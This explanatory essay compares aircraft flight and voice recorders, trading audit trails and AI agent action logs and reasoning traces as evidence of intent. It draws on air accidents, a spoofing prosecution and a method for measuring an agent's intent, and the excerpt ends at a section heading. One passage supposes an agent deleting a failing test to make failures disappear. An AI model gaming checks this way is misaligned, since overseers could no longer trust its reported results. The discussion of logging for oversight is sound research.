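# Recording intent as well as actions: cockpit voice recorders and AI reasoning traces

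## What do flight data recorders, voice recorders and AI logs each record?

Large commercial aircraft carry two crash-protected recorders, known as black boxes. The flight data recorder stores measurements from the aircraft and the positions of its controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's speech, radio calls and other cockpit sounds. After an accident, investigators use the flight data to establish precisely what the aircraft did, and the speech to get some idea of what the crew were trying to do. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, also leave records of what they do. Many write out some reasoning before they act, and that text may or may not be a counterpart to cockpit speech.

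In a hypothetical case, a twin-engine airliner is cruising when the thrust lever for the left engine moves back to idle. The flight data recorder logs the lever angle changing over two seconds, then a drop in engine speed and fuel flow. An investigator with only this data, however accurate, couldn't tell whether a pilot distrusted the engine, meant to move the other lever, or knocked this one with an elbow. On the voice recording from the same seconds, the captain says, "I can smell burning. I'll bring the left one back and see if it clears." This gives the investigator a reason for the movement and something new to check, since the captain could have been wrong about where the smell came from.

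### What each aircraft recorder captures

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, describes both devices in its public guide *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*. Regulations require the data recorder on a newly built aircraft to monitor at least 88 parameters, including time, altitude, airspeed and heading. Some recorders also track more than 1,000 other items, such as flap position and smoke alarms. The NTSB can use this data to build a computer animation of a flight's last moments.

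The voice recorder and the data recorder both hold information about the aircraft and the crew. The voice recorder's microphone, which usually sits on the overhead panel between the pilots, picks up engine noise, stall warnings and stray clicks. From these sounds, investigators can often work out engine speed or when a system failed. The data recorder stores control positions, which mostly reflect what the pilots did. Only the voice recorder can capture what people say at the time about what they see and plan to do.

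The US Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) lists "flight crew verbalizations of intentions and coordination" and the pilots' awareness of the aircraft among the contents of a voice recording. The agency says the recording lets investigators examine factors such as decision-making, distraction, workload and fatigue more thoroughly. The voice recorder captures only the intentions that someone speaks aloud, so if a captain pulls a lever back in silence, the only record is of the lever's movement.

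### From 30 minutes to 25 hours

The case for recording speech arose because crash investigators lacked other evidence. Two Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in 1953 with no survivors. David Warren, a fuel chemist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne, sat in on meetings where experts tried to find the cause from little more than tangled metal. According to *The Black Box*, an Australian account of the invention, Warren reasoned that the crew might well have known what the experts could not find out, and that their conversation during the emergency might have revealed it.

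Warren's idea became practical with the Minifon, a small steel-wire recorder he had bought to copy jazz records for friends, according to Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder*. His 1954 report on the proposal met little interest, so he built a demonstration unit. He did so in his own time, according to *David Warren*, an account by DST Group, the Australian defence science agency. The unit kept the last four hours of speech and put instrument readings on the same wire. The Royal Australian Air Force predicted "more expletives than explanations", because people in an emergency may not say anything useful. The pilots' federation objected to the eavesdropping.

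A visiting British official took up the idea in 1958. After a Fokker Friendship crashed at Mackay, Queensland, in 1960, the judge who led the inquiry ordered Australian airliners to carry voice recorders from January 1963, but technical problems delayed installation until 1967. Museums Victoria calls Australia the first country with mandatory cockpit voice recording. Australia does seem to have been the first to order the recorders, but it is doubtful that it was the first to install them, because the first American deadline was in July 1966.

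That deadline came from the FAA's *Installation of Cockpit Voice Recorders in Large Airplanes* (1964). It applied to large turbine-powered airliners, while pressurised four-engine piston aircraft had until January 1967. The airlines' trade body had urged the FAA to concentrate on better data recorders instead. It argued that speech could mislead, because a pilot might remark that the approach lights are not visible, see them a moment later, and say nothing more. The FAA conceded that fragments of speech would sometimes mislead, but expected them to help in most cases. It wanted a second device because a flight recorder supplies information about the aeroplane, and investigators also need the crew's own observation and analysis of the situation. The airlines' objection still applies to any record of what someone says or writes while acting.

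The 1964 rule let the recorder erase anything older than 30 minutes. Investigators too often received recordings that began when the crew were already well into discussing the problem, so the FAA's *Revisions to Cockpit Voice Recorder and Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations* (2008) raised the minimum to two hours for airliners and for newly built aircraft. The 2008 rule also required aircraft with newly installed datalink, which carries some cockpit communication as text instead of speech, to record those messages.

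Two hours was also too short, mainly for incidents without a crash, because a recorder that keeps running after a near miss eventually overwrites the audio of it. In July 2017, an Air Canada A320 crew cleared to land at San Francisco lined up with a parallel taxiway instead of the runway. The aircraft descended to 100 feet and passed over two others before it climbed away. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious this was, the recorder had overwritten the audio of the approach. The NTSB still identified several safety issues, but according to the FAA it had no direct evidence of how the crew made decisions or perceived their surroundings. The NTSB had listed 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and counted at least 14 more by January 2024.

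US law now requires 25 hours of cockpit voice recording on airliners built after 16 May 2025 and gives operators until May 2030 to refit those already flying. The 2026 rule extends the requirement in stages to smaller new aircraft. European regulators have required the same duration on heavy new aircraft since 2021. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a shorter-duration one, so storage is no longer much of an obstacle.

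### Orders, agents and reasoning traces

Many other records also capture only actions. An order audit trail, for example, is a time-stamped record of every order that traders place, change, cancel or execute in a financial market. It can show that someone entered a large sell order and cancelled it 400 milliseconds later, but not whether the trader changed their mind or never meant to sell.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. Today an agent is usually a language model with access to tools such as a browser, a coding environment or a bank account, plus the software that passes messages between the model and the tools. An agent may hand part of its task to another agent, called a subagent. If the subagent receives an instruction without the reason for it, the reason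 is in the record of the agent that gave the instruction.

An action log records what an agent did: its tool calls, messages and file changes, and their results. (Ezell and colleagues use a broader term, activity log, for everything that enters or leaves the system, including reasoning.) Some engineers already build such logs with aircraft in mind. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source "black-box recorder" that packs each run of an agent into a sealed bundle of files, which an auditor can later inspect and, within limits, replay. The design starts from four questions, none of them about what the agent was trying to achieve. After an incident, people want to know exactly what the agent did, whether they can trust the record, whether they can reproduce the run, and what changed and what else it affected.

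A log can be complete for an engineer's purposes and still omit why an agent acted as it did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives examples. A history of tool calls may show that an agent sent a message but not which user request authorised the recipient. A code repository may preserve every edit without recording why the agent treated a shared file as part of its job.

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or an action. A reader may see the raw trace or a summary that the provider shows instead. Both resemble cockpit speech in that they are produced close to the action and often describe the plan. However, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) and other work give reasons to doubt that the trace reflects what produced the answer.

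Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe two runs that only a record of the agent's reasoning would distinguish. In both, the agent is diagnosing a database that users cannot reach, and it checks the listener, the program that accepts incoming connections. In one run it does this because it is working through the layers of the system from the top down, and in the other because it spotted the letters "TNS" in an error message. The tool calls and results are identical. An engineer who wants to know how the agent will handle the next fault needs the reason, since the first approach should carry over to a fault with a different error message and the second may not. Vispute and Kadam think existing tools do well at recording tool calls and results, the "mechanical layer" of agent behaviour. They propose that agents also fill in a field for intent at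 every step, but concede that an agent may make up a tidy reason afterwards.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs along with its reasoning traces, including how the agent broke down its goal and which plans it rejected. A log of actions will rarely contain rejected plans, because the agent never carried them out.

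Someone then has to line the two records up. In 1964 the FAA saw no need for a shared time signal on the aircraft's two recorders, reasoning that the impact of a crash would mark the same instant on both. AI agents' logs have no equivalent event to align them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends tying every view of the record to the same action identifier, so that a later explanation cannot become separated from the event it explains.

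### Action, knowledge, intent and motive

The question of why something happened can have several answers, as the example of the captain and the thrust lever shows. The action is what the captain did, which was to move the left lever to idle. Knowledge is what the captain had noticed and believed at the time. The captain had noticed the smell and believed, perhaps wrongly, that it came from the left engine. Intent is what the captain was trying to do, which was to stop the burning. Motive is why the captain wanted to stop it. The obvious motive is fear of a fire, but a captain who mainly wanted to avoid diverting the flight might pull the same lever with the same intent.

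Investigators can easily mistake proof of knowledge or motive for proof of intent. Showing that a trader knew a cancelled order would move the price does not yet show that the trader placed it for that purpose. If the trader also stood to gain, that is a motive, but many honest traders have the same motive.

The same division applies to an AI agent, though it is less clear what counts as a motive. Suppose an agent is told to get a program's tests passing, and it deletes one of the tests. The action log records the deletion, and the files the agent opened beforehand give some idea of what information it had. It might have intended to remove a test for a feature that no longer exists, or to make a failure disappear. Its motive might be the user's instruction or some tendency that training rewarded.

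Applied to an AI system, "intent" means a goal that explains what the system did and predicts what it would do if circumstances changed. For example, an agent trying to clear out obsolete tests would leave a failing test alone if the feature still exists, whereas an agent trying to make failures disappear would delete it. Such predictions can be checked against the agent's behaviour without knowing whether it is conscious or experiences wanting things. Ezell and colleagues similarly use words such as "understanding" and "decision-making" to form hypotheses about an agent's errors without implying a human-like mental state. If no single goal predicts what an agent does from one case to the next, the question of its intent has no good answer.

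A reasoning trace can contain a plain statement of such a goal just before the action, much like the captain's remark. Can an investigator use the trace in place of the voice recording, and learn as much from it and the action log as from both aircraft recorders?

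## How much has cockpit speech told investigators about what crews intended?

Whether a reasoning trace could stand in for a voice recording depends partly on how much investigators have learned from voice recordings. In a letter about recording times, the NTSB (2024) called voice recorders among its most valuable tools because they capture what a crew intended, and how its members coordinated, at the time. Four investigations in which intentions were important only partly support this claim. These are hard cases, and the crew's words may be much plainer in an ordinary accident.

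### San Francisco, 2017: no recording

After the Air Canada near miss at San Francisco, investigators knew the aircraft's path very well. Flight data showed that the A320 was lined up with the taxiway for the last three nautical miles of the approach (Flight Safety Australia, 2017). Visibility was good that night, and the captain had more than 20,000 hours of experience. According to the aviation news site AirlineGeeks, the pilots pushed the thrust levers forward at about 85 feet. Four airliners were waiting on the taxiway, and the aircraft sank to 59 feet before it began to climb.

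The NTSB attributed the San Francisco taxiway overflight to the crew's lack of awareness, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Crew Lack of Awareness Cited in SFO Taxiway Overflight Incident* (2018). Nobody suspects the crew of meaning to land on the taxiway, but a pilot who did mean to would have produced much the same data.

The decision at 85 feet is especially hard to reconstruct. The pilots did not recall seeing any aircraft on the taxiway, so something else may have prompted them to climb, or they may have seen the aircraft and forgotten. One remark in the cockpit would probably have shown which. The NTSB had to reach its findings without hearing anything the pilots said to each other. It named fatigue and expectation bias (the tendency to see what one expects to see) among the contributing factors, as the Flight Safety Foundation noted.

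The recorder recorded over the audio because nobody notified the NTSB for nearly two days, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. A crew can save a recording by switching the recorder off straight after landing, but someone must first realise that the event was serious. Even a 25-hour recorder could lose the audio during a two-day delay, although it runs only while the aircraft has power and so can take longer than 25 hours to fill.

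In its 2024 letter, the NTSB mentions 33 other events with overwritten audio besides the San Francisco one. In some, the crew were slow to recognise that the event was serious, and in others the flight continued for more than two hours afterwards. The FAA's figure of 14 events up to 2018 is lower, apparently because it leaves out a separate list of flights that continued past the two-hour limit.

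Seven of the 14 investigations that lost audio after 2018 concerned runway incursions in 2023, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person was wrongly on a runway. Another concerned the Alaska Airlines 737 that suddenly lost cabin pressure in January 2024. The cockpit door came open, and the pilots had trouble communicating with the cabin crew and air traffic control. The NTSB wanted the audio to work out what the cockpit conditions were and which alarms were sounding.

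Investigators can question the pilots after a near miss, but they are more likely to have the cockpit recording after a fatal crash, when they cannot ask the crew what they meant. The crash usually cuts the recorder's power, which preserves the audio.

### EgyptAir 990, 1999: a phrase with two readings

EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo, crashed into the Atlantic on 31 October 1999, killing all 217 people on board. The flight was long enough to need two crews. About 20 minutes after take-off, the relief first officer, from the second crew, proposed starting his shift early, and the first officer on duty gave up the seat with some grumbling. Shortly before 1.50 am, the captain went to the toilet and left the relief first officer at the controls.

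Investigators lined up the two recordings to within about a second. The main events, as the NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) sets them out, were these:

| Time (am) | Flight data recorder | Cockpit voice recorder |
|---|---|---|
| 1:48:18 | Normal cruise | Sound like the cockpit door, as the captain leaves |
| 1:48:30 | Normal cruise | An unintelligible comment |
| 1:48:40 | Normal cruise | Relief first officer, quietly: "I rely on God" |
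| 1:49:45 | Autopilot disconnects | No warning tone |
| 1:49:48 | Nearly level flight | "I rely on God" |
| 1:49:53–54 | Throttles move to idle, elevators move nose-down | |
| 1:49:57–1:50:05 | Aircraft pitches down and descends | "I rely on God", seven more times |
| 1:50:06–08 | Aircraft exceeds its maximum operating speed | Captain, returning: "What's happening?" Relief first officer repeats the phrase twice more |
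| 1:50:15 | Elevators begin to move nose-up | Captain asks again |
| 1:50:21–23 | Left and right elevators move in opposite directions, both engine switches move to cutoff | |
| 1:50:24–30 | Throttles move to full power | Captain: "Did you shut the engine(s)?" Later, relief first officer: "It's shut" |
| 1:50:31–37 | Elevators remain split | Captain, repeatedly: "Pull with me" |

Both recorders then stopped because shutting down the engines had cut their electrical power. Radar shows that the aircraft climbed back to about 25,000 feet before its last descent, but there is no record of what either pilot said or did in that time.

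The disputed words were *Tawakkalt ala Allah*. Investigators first translated them as "I place my fate in the hands of God", which sounds like a man preparing to die, and later as "I rely on God". EgyptAir and the Egyptian aviation authority told the NTSB that ordinary Egyptians often use the phrase to ask for help with whatever they are doing. In its response to the final report, according to the trade publication The Air Current, the authority argued that nobody about to do something evil would ever use the phrase. It also objected that the NTSB had found no motive.

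The phrase's everyday use is a good reason not to treat it as a confession. It is a much weaker defence, because a phrase that people say before any sort of task gives no clue to what this task was. The claim that no wrongdoer would ever say it is also very sweeping.

The timing of the words is more informative than their translation. The relief first officer first spoke them 65 seconds before the autopilot disconnected, and the NTSB found no sound or event on either recorder to suggest that anything was wrong by then. The warning tone that sounds unless a pilot disconnects the autopilot by hand is also missing, which suggests a manual disconnection. Neither recording shows a fault that might have led him to pray for help.

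The captain said "shut the engines" at 1:50:28, at least five seconds after both switches had moved. Those words therefore cannot have caused the shutdown, although they could be mistaken for an order that the relief first officer obeyed.

The group could not resolve every sound this way. Ten seconds before the first "I rely on God", the voice recorder picked up a three-syllable comment. Four of the Arabic speakers who studied it thought it resembled "control it", one English speaker heard something like "hydraulic", and five other members of the group could not identify it. A remark about the hydraulics would fit Egypt's account of the crash rather well, but the evidence for it is very weak because only one listener heard the comment that way.

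The NTSB concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs caused the crash, but that the reason for them "was not determined". It had the phrase on the recording eleven times, with the time of each, yet it stated in a passage quoted by the newspaper Dawn that it had reached no conclusion about his intent or motivation. The Egyptian team proposed instead that two of the actuators that move the elevators had failed. According to the aviation journalist David Learmount, the team called this plausible and consistent with the recorded data but could not confirm it. The two sides agreed on the flight path but on little else. The NTSB's chairman had already complained in 2000 that the agency had no direct evidence of what happened in the cockpit, and had asked for cameras.

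### Air India 171, 2025: a question and a denial

The crew of Air India 171 did talk about the action that mattered. The Boeing 787 took off from Ahmedabad for London on 12 June 2025 and crashed almost at once, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report a month later, and the aviation blog Live From A Lounge reproduced its timings from the flight data. The aircraft left the ground at 08:08:39 UTC and reached 180 knots about three seconds later. Immediately afterwards, the two fuel control switches moved from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart, and both engines began to lose speed.

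The AAIB wrote that the switches "transitioned", a verb that leaves open who or what moved them. It reported only one exchange from the voice recording, in which one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel and the other replied that he had not. It paraphrased the exchange without identifying the speakers or giving a time. The AAIB drew no conclusions and apportioned no blame (Fortune, 2025).

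The question implies that the other pilot moved the switches, and the denial contradicts this, so one of the two must be wrong. This could be an honest mistake. The pilot who asked may have noticed the switches in the wrong position and jumped to a conclusion, or the pilot who answered may have moved them without being aware of it. Either pilot could also have lied. According to The Air Current, the preliminary report convinced some people in the industry that a pilot had almost certainly acted on purpose, while others took the denial as clear evidence that he had not. An Indian pilots' association condemned the talk of suicide as reckless. Outsiders had no good way to choose between these readings without knowing which pilot said what, and in what tone.

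The time of the exchange would help. If the question came within a second or so of the first switch moving, the pilot who asked had probably been looking at the switches or had seen a hand near them. If it came several seconds later, the pilot could have been guessing from the loss of thrust. The full recording should contain the time of the question, and investigators can compare it with the switch data to a fraction of a second.

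In the meantime, investigators have prepared a transcript of the voice recording and carried out a psychological autopsy, according to a July 2026 court filing reported in CNA's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026). A psychological autopsy tries to reconstruct a dead person's state of mind, usually from records and interviews with people who knew them. The filing did not identify the person studied. Such a study may find a motive, or the lack of one, but it cannot establish who moved a switch.

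Investigators also examined the fuel switches, each of which has a lock to prevent accidental movement. Concerns about these locks had arisen before the crash, but Air India had not carried out the optional inspections that followed. In late July 2026 a junior aviation minister told parliament that investigators had so far found no defect in the locking mechanism, according to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch of 2025 crashed* (2026). *Air India AI-171 Crash* (Mehta, 2026) reported that further technical inspections were still under way. A sound lock would make it less likely that the switches slipped by themselves, but it would not show which pilot moved them, if either did, or whether that pilot meant to cut off the fuel or reached for the wrong control.

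*Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told* (James, 2026) reports that the government told India's Supreme Court on 18 November 2026 that it needed another two to three weeks to finish the final report, which would have put publication between 2 and 9 December. The report had not appeared when James wrote on 21 November, and the official findings public by then had not established who or what moved the switches.

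### Germanwings 9525, 2015: a descent without speech

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf crashed into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, concluded that the co-pilot had crashed the plane deliberately. He said nothing to explain why, and according to the BEA's *Final Report* (2016) he did not answer anyone who tried to reach him.

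The captain left the cockpit at 9:30 UTC after asking the co-pilot to take over the radio, which the co-pilot acknowledged. Twenty-six seconds after the door closed, the altitude selected on the autopilot changed from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest value an A320 accepts, and the aircraft began to descend. Over the next few minutes the flight data recorder logged several changes to the target speed, which ended at the highest setting available. These changes are strong evidence that the co-pilot had not passed out.

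The voice recorder supplied the rest of the evidence, even without his voice. It picked up the buzzer at the cockpit door, four calls from the cabin interphone, knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened and, near the end, violent blows on the door. Controllers and another aircraft made more than a dozen radio calls. Throughout, the microphones recorded one person breathing, until seven seconds before impact.

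The breathing appeared on both pilots' audio channels, so the BEA had to work out whose it was. Investigators attributed it to the co-pilot because it continued while the captain was talking and stopped while the co-pilot was eating, when he would have moved his microphone or taken off his headset. The breathing shows that he was alive, and the speed changes show that he was also active for at least part of the descent.

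Investigators learned much less from other sounds. The BEA detected more than a hundred noises between the captain's departure and the crash, but could not identify the vast majority. It flew a similar A320 to record switches, knobs, doors and seat buckles for comparison. The tests helped it recognise the movement of a seat, a table and an armrest, but it could not positively identify the sound of the switch that locks the cockpit door. A loud clack during the first door buzzer matched none of these recordings.

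Some of the most important evidence of planning came from the outbound flight that morning, which had the same two pilots. The captain left the cockpit at 7:19:59. About 50 seconds later, the selected altitude dropped to 100 feet for three seconds, jumped to the maximum of 49,000 feet and went back to 35,000. A minute and a half after that, it returned to 100 feet and stayed there most of the time until 7:24:13, when it settled at 25,000 feet, two seconds before the captain buzzed to come back in.

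None of these selections affected the aircraft's path, because the autopilot was already flying a normal descent. Nation News reported that Rémi Jouty, the BEA's director, gave this as the reason the captain noticed nothing. French controllers could not see the selections either, because their screens did not yet display the selected altitude.

The BEA could place the captain's absence and the altitude selections on one timeline only because it had matched the two recorders. It aligned the voice recording with the air traffic control tapes, which carried a reliable clock, then matched the flight data to the voice recording using radio calls and cockpit alarms that appeared in both. The flight data alone would show a pilot turning an altitude knob to odd values during a descent, perhaps out of boredom. The door sounds show that he was alone at the time, and the crash two hours later shows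 that the same selection could bring down an aircraft.

This evidence also depended on how much each recorder could hold. The data recorder kept at least 25 hours, so it captured the whole first flight. The best-quality audio channels kept only about 31 minutes, all from the second flight. The door sounds from the first flight survived on the two-hour channels, but a recorder built to the old 30-minute minimum would have erased them.

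The BEA stated that the co-pilot's actions on the first flight "may be interpreted as a rehearsal for suicide", but it said much more firmly that he intentionally set the fatal descent. This difference seems right, because the selections on the first flight are open to other explanations when taken alone and became incriminating mainly because of what followed. Antoine Amar, an official of the main French pilots' union who had flown the A320, told reporters that the changes were not normal but added, "I can't tell you what was going on in his head."

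The reason for the co-pilot's actions remained uncertain. He had consulted several doctors since December 2014, and one had referred him for hospital treatment for a possible psychosis two weeks before the crash. Most of the experts the BEA consulted thought the records were consistent with a psychotic depressive episode, but they could not make an unambiguous diagnosis, partly because his relatives and private doctors declined to be interviewed. The BEA suggested that he may have hidden his illness because he feared losing his licence and income, or because the illness had impaired his judgement. Fear for his career might explain why he kept flying, but not why he flew into a mountain. The BEA was also unsure why he ignored the calls and the knocking. It thought he might have been in the narrowed state of mind that is common in people who are killing themselves, in which case he may not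 have chosen to stay silent.

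## Can intent be worked out from the record of actions alone?

A record of actions can sometimes do much to establish intent. The finding against the Germanwings co-pilot, for example, rested largely on the movements of an altitude knob. Intent is harder to establish this way in financial markets. Regulators hold an enormous record of what traders did, but spoofing, one of the offences they pursue, is an otherwise ordinary action done with a particular intent.

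### What the Consolidated Audit Trail records

The Consolidated Audit Trail is the main order audit trail for US shares and options. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 613, under which it ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build the trail. They reported it fully in place only in July 2024. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the trail records each order from its origin, through every firm that handles it, to its cancellation or execution. Each firm gives the order its own identifier, and the operator links these identifiers into a chain. In 2024 the trail took in 154 trillion events, more than ten times the yearly volume in the original plan.

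Records of cancelled orders are essential for investigating spoofing, because the orders that matter most in a spoofing scheme rarely lead to a trade. An older system that regulators still use to request data from brokers covers only executed trades, so the SEC relies on the audit trail to look for spoofing.

An entry in the trail gives the security, the price, the size, whether it is a buy or sell order, how long it remains valid and any special handling instructions. A few of these fields come close to recording an intention. A time limit sets when the exchange will cancel the order, and an entry for an options order usually shows whether it opens or closes a position. But a trader who plans to cancel half a second later, by hand or with private software, doesn't have to record that plan in any field.

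The trail contains no conversation either. Brokers on exchange floors still call out some orders and quotes, but firms do not have to report these announcements until 31 July 2030 at the earliest. Even if firms start reporting them, the announcements are offers to trade, so they would add more actions to the record but few of the reasons behind them.

Since January 2026, the trail has not had to include customers' names or addresses. A code still links each customer's orders across brokers, but a regulator who finds a suspicious pattern must ask a broker who the customer is.

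The SEC now wants to run the trail itself. On 20 November 2026 it proposed rescinding Rule 613 (*SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail*, Newsroom America, 2026). Congress would fund the system, and exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data as before (*SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, Legis1, 2026). The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment. The SEC's chairman had already warned in a letter that the transition would probably last until late 2027 (Atkins, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, Markets Media, 2026). The proposal would mainly change who runs and pays for the record, so it would do little to make traders' intentions easier to see.

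### An offence defined by intent

Congress outlawed spoofing on US commodities exchanges in 2010. The statute defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Cancelling an order is legal and very common, so a cancelled order is spoofing only if the trader already intended to cancel it when placing it.

In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), an opinion for the federal appeals court in Chicago, Judge Kenneth Ripple explained how the scheme works. Suppose corn futures trade at $3.05 a bushel and a dishonest trader wants to buy at $3.00. The trader places a small order to buy at $3.00, then several large orders to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on. Other traders see what looks like a rush to sell, and the price drops. Once someone has filled the small order at $3.00, the trader cancels the large ones. The trader can then reverse the scheme to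 sell the corn at a higher price.

An honest trader may also place a large order and cancel it almost at once. A fill-or-kill order, for example, is cancelled automatically unless the exchange can execute it in full immediately. According to Ripple, an honest trader is willing to trade under some condition and cancels if that condition fails, while a spoofer never intends the large orders to be executed.

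### The case against Michael Coscia

Michael Coscia traded futures using two computer programs he had commissioned. Over about ten weeks in 2011, they placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned him $1.4 million. In 2015 a jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and he received a three-year prison sentence.

One round of trading in copper futures shows the pattern. Coscia offered five contracts for sale at 32755, slightly above the market, and placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. The price rose and his five contracts sold. He then bid for five contracts at 32750 and placed sell orders for 184 contracts at 32770 and 32765. The price fell, he bought his five contracts back, and the program cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second, and he gained the smallest possible price step on each of the five contracts. The programs repeated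 the process tens of thousands of times.

A single round like this proves very little, but the evidence became strong when prosecutors combined Coscia's orders and compared them with other traders'. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the market filled 35.61% of his small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. On the Intercontinental Exchange, the figures were about 52% and 0.5%. A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that most traders place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of large orders from other high-frequency traders. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, while the ratio for other traders ranged from 0.91 to 2.64.

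Coscia's lawyers replied that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and that nothing tangible separated his intent from theirs. They also argued that his orders were real, because anyone could have accepted them while they were open, and that at times he risked up to $50 million. A high cancellation rate alone is weak evidence, but the gap between his large and small orders is much harder to explain innocently, because he placed both in the same market at almost the same moment.

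Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, also testified for the prosecution about what the software was for. He said Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market, which Park took to mean provoking a reaction from other traders' algorithms. He also said the programs cancelled a large order after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or when the small order had traded in full, or when someone began to fill the large order.

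The last of these conditions is the most damaging. A trader who wants to sell 184 contracts has no obvious reason to withdraw when a buyer appears. Coscia had not given the small orders the same protection. Before the trial, the futures regulator asked him why, and he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At the trial, he said cancelling reduced his risk, which he had thought was common sense.

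That explanation may well be true, but it hardly helps him, because a trader can intend from the outset to cancel an order because letting it trade would be risky. He also said he had noticed that more trading takes place when one side of the market is larger than the other. This explains the large orders without suggesting that he wanted them to trade.

At the appeal hearing, Judge Ripple called Park's testimony critical to showing Coscia's intention, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017). In his written opinion, he put more weight on the evidence as a whole and noted that no single item in a circumstantial case has to prove spoofing. The appeals court also had a narrower question to answer than the jury, which was whether a reasonable jury could have found intent beyond reasonable doubt. It thought that a jury "easily could have".

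So the case is only partly an example of reading intent from actions alone. The order records might have been enough to convict Coscia, but nobody can know, because the jury also heard about the decoy. The cancellation rules are a third kind of evidence. They show what his programs would have done in situations that seldom arose, such as a buyer accepting a large order, rather than what he did or why he did it.

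### Chat messages and recorded calls

Traders sometimes describe their own methods in writing. In 2021 a federal jury in Chicago convicted Edward Bases and John Pacilio, former precious-metals traders at Merrill Lynch, of fraud over a spoofing scheme. Prosecutors had order data and chat messages from the period. In one message a trader told colleagues that spoofing would really move the market, and in another a trader said how easy the market was to manipulate.

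Such messages are good evidence that a trader knew the technique and what it could achieve, but they don't identify which orders were spoofs. To work that out, someone has to match the messages to the order record by time, much as the EgyptAir investigators matched the relief first officer's words to the movements of the controls. A boast about manipulation is much stronger evidence about a large cancelled order if it was sent seconds after the cancellation than if it was sent a month later.

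MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on financial markets, requires investment firms to keep this kind of evidence. Under Article 16(7), they must record telephone calls and electronic messages that relate to trades on their own account or to handling clients' orders. This includes conversations intended to lead to a trade, even if the trade never happens, which is useful when the suspicious event is a cancelled order. Firms must keep the recordings for five years, or for up to seven if a regulator asks.

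The EU rule is the closest thing markets have to a cockpit voice recorder, but it covers only traders' communications about specified kinds of business. A cockpit microphone picks up anything said within range, including remarks to nobody in particular. Coscia's most revealing words were a request to a programmer, which might well fall outside the rule. Once the software was running, he had no need to discuss any order with anyone.

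### Measuring intent from behaviour

Much of the evidence against Coscia came from comparing his orders with what a trader who wanted to trade would have done. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, turns this kind of comparison into a calculation for autonomous systems. It treats the world as a set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to other states with known probabilities (a Markov decision process). The agent's policy is the rule that determines its action in every state. A possible goal is a set of states, such as all those in which a car has hit a pedestrian.

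For any state, the method computes three probabilities of eventually reaching the goal. P_max is the probability under the policy most likely to reach it, P_min is the probability under the policy least likely to, and P_agent is the probability under the agent's own policy. An agent with perfect knowledge and perfect execution that intended the goal would always match P_max. Real agents fall short because of incomplete training, an inaccurate picture of the world or other goals that compete with this one. The thesis therefore measures how close they come:

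agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency is how much difference the agent's choices could make to the outcome. The intention quotient is where the agent's policy falls on a scale from 0, for the policy that best avoids the goal, to 1, for the policy that best pursues it.

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. The most dangerous policy would hit the pedestrian with probability 0.9, the safest with probability 0.1, and the car's own policy with probability 0.7. The agency is the difference between the first two, 0.8, and the intention quotient is 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 0.75. A moment later the car is on a wet patch where the brakes barely work. The most dangerous and safest policies now give 0.9 and 0.8, and the car's own policy gives 0.81, so the agency and the quotient are both 0.1. A plain average of the two quotients would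 be about 0.43. The thesis weights each quotient by its agency, which gives 0.68, because the car had far more control at the first moment.

Cano Córdoba tested the method on a simulated collision of this sort, in which a parked truck hides the pedestrian and a puddle makes the road slippery. To count as evidence of intent, the quotient had to reach 0.75 and the average agency 0.5. With the same agency, a quotient of 0.25 or less would have counted as evidence that the car did not intend the collision. The car's quotient was 0.73, just short of the threshold, but its agency was only 0.18, so the method returned no verdict. The car had behaved almost as it would have if it were trying to hit someone, but at a time when it could do little to change the outcome.

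To generate more evidence, the program kept the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian but varied other conditions, including how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck blocked the view. It calculated what the car's policy would do in each variant. With 20 variants added to the original collision, both scores passed their thresholds and the method found evidence of intent. This was correct, since Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. However, the test was fairly easy, with a handmade agent in a world of about 120,000 states.

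### What the calculation needs
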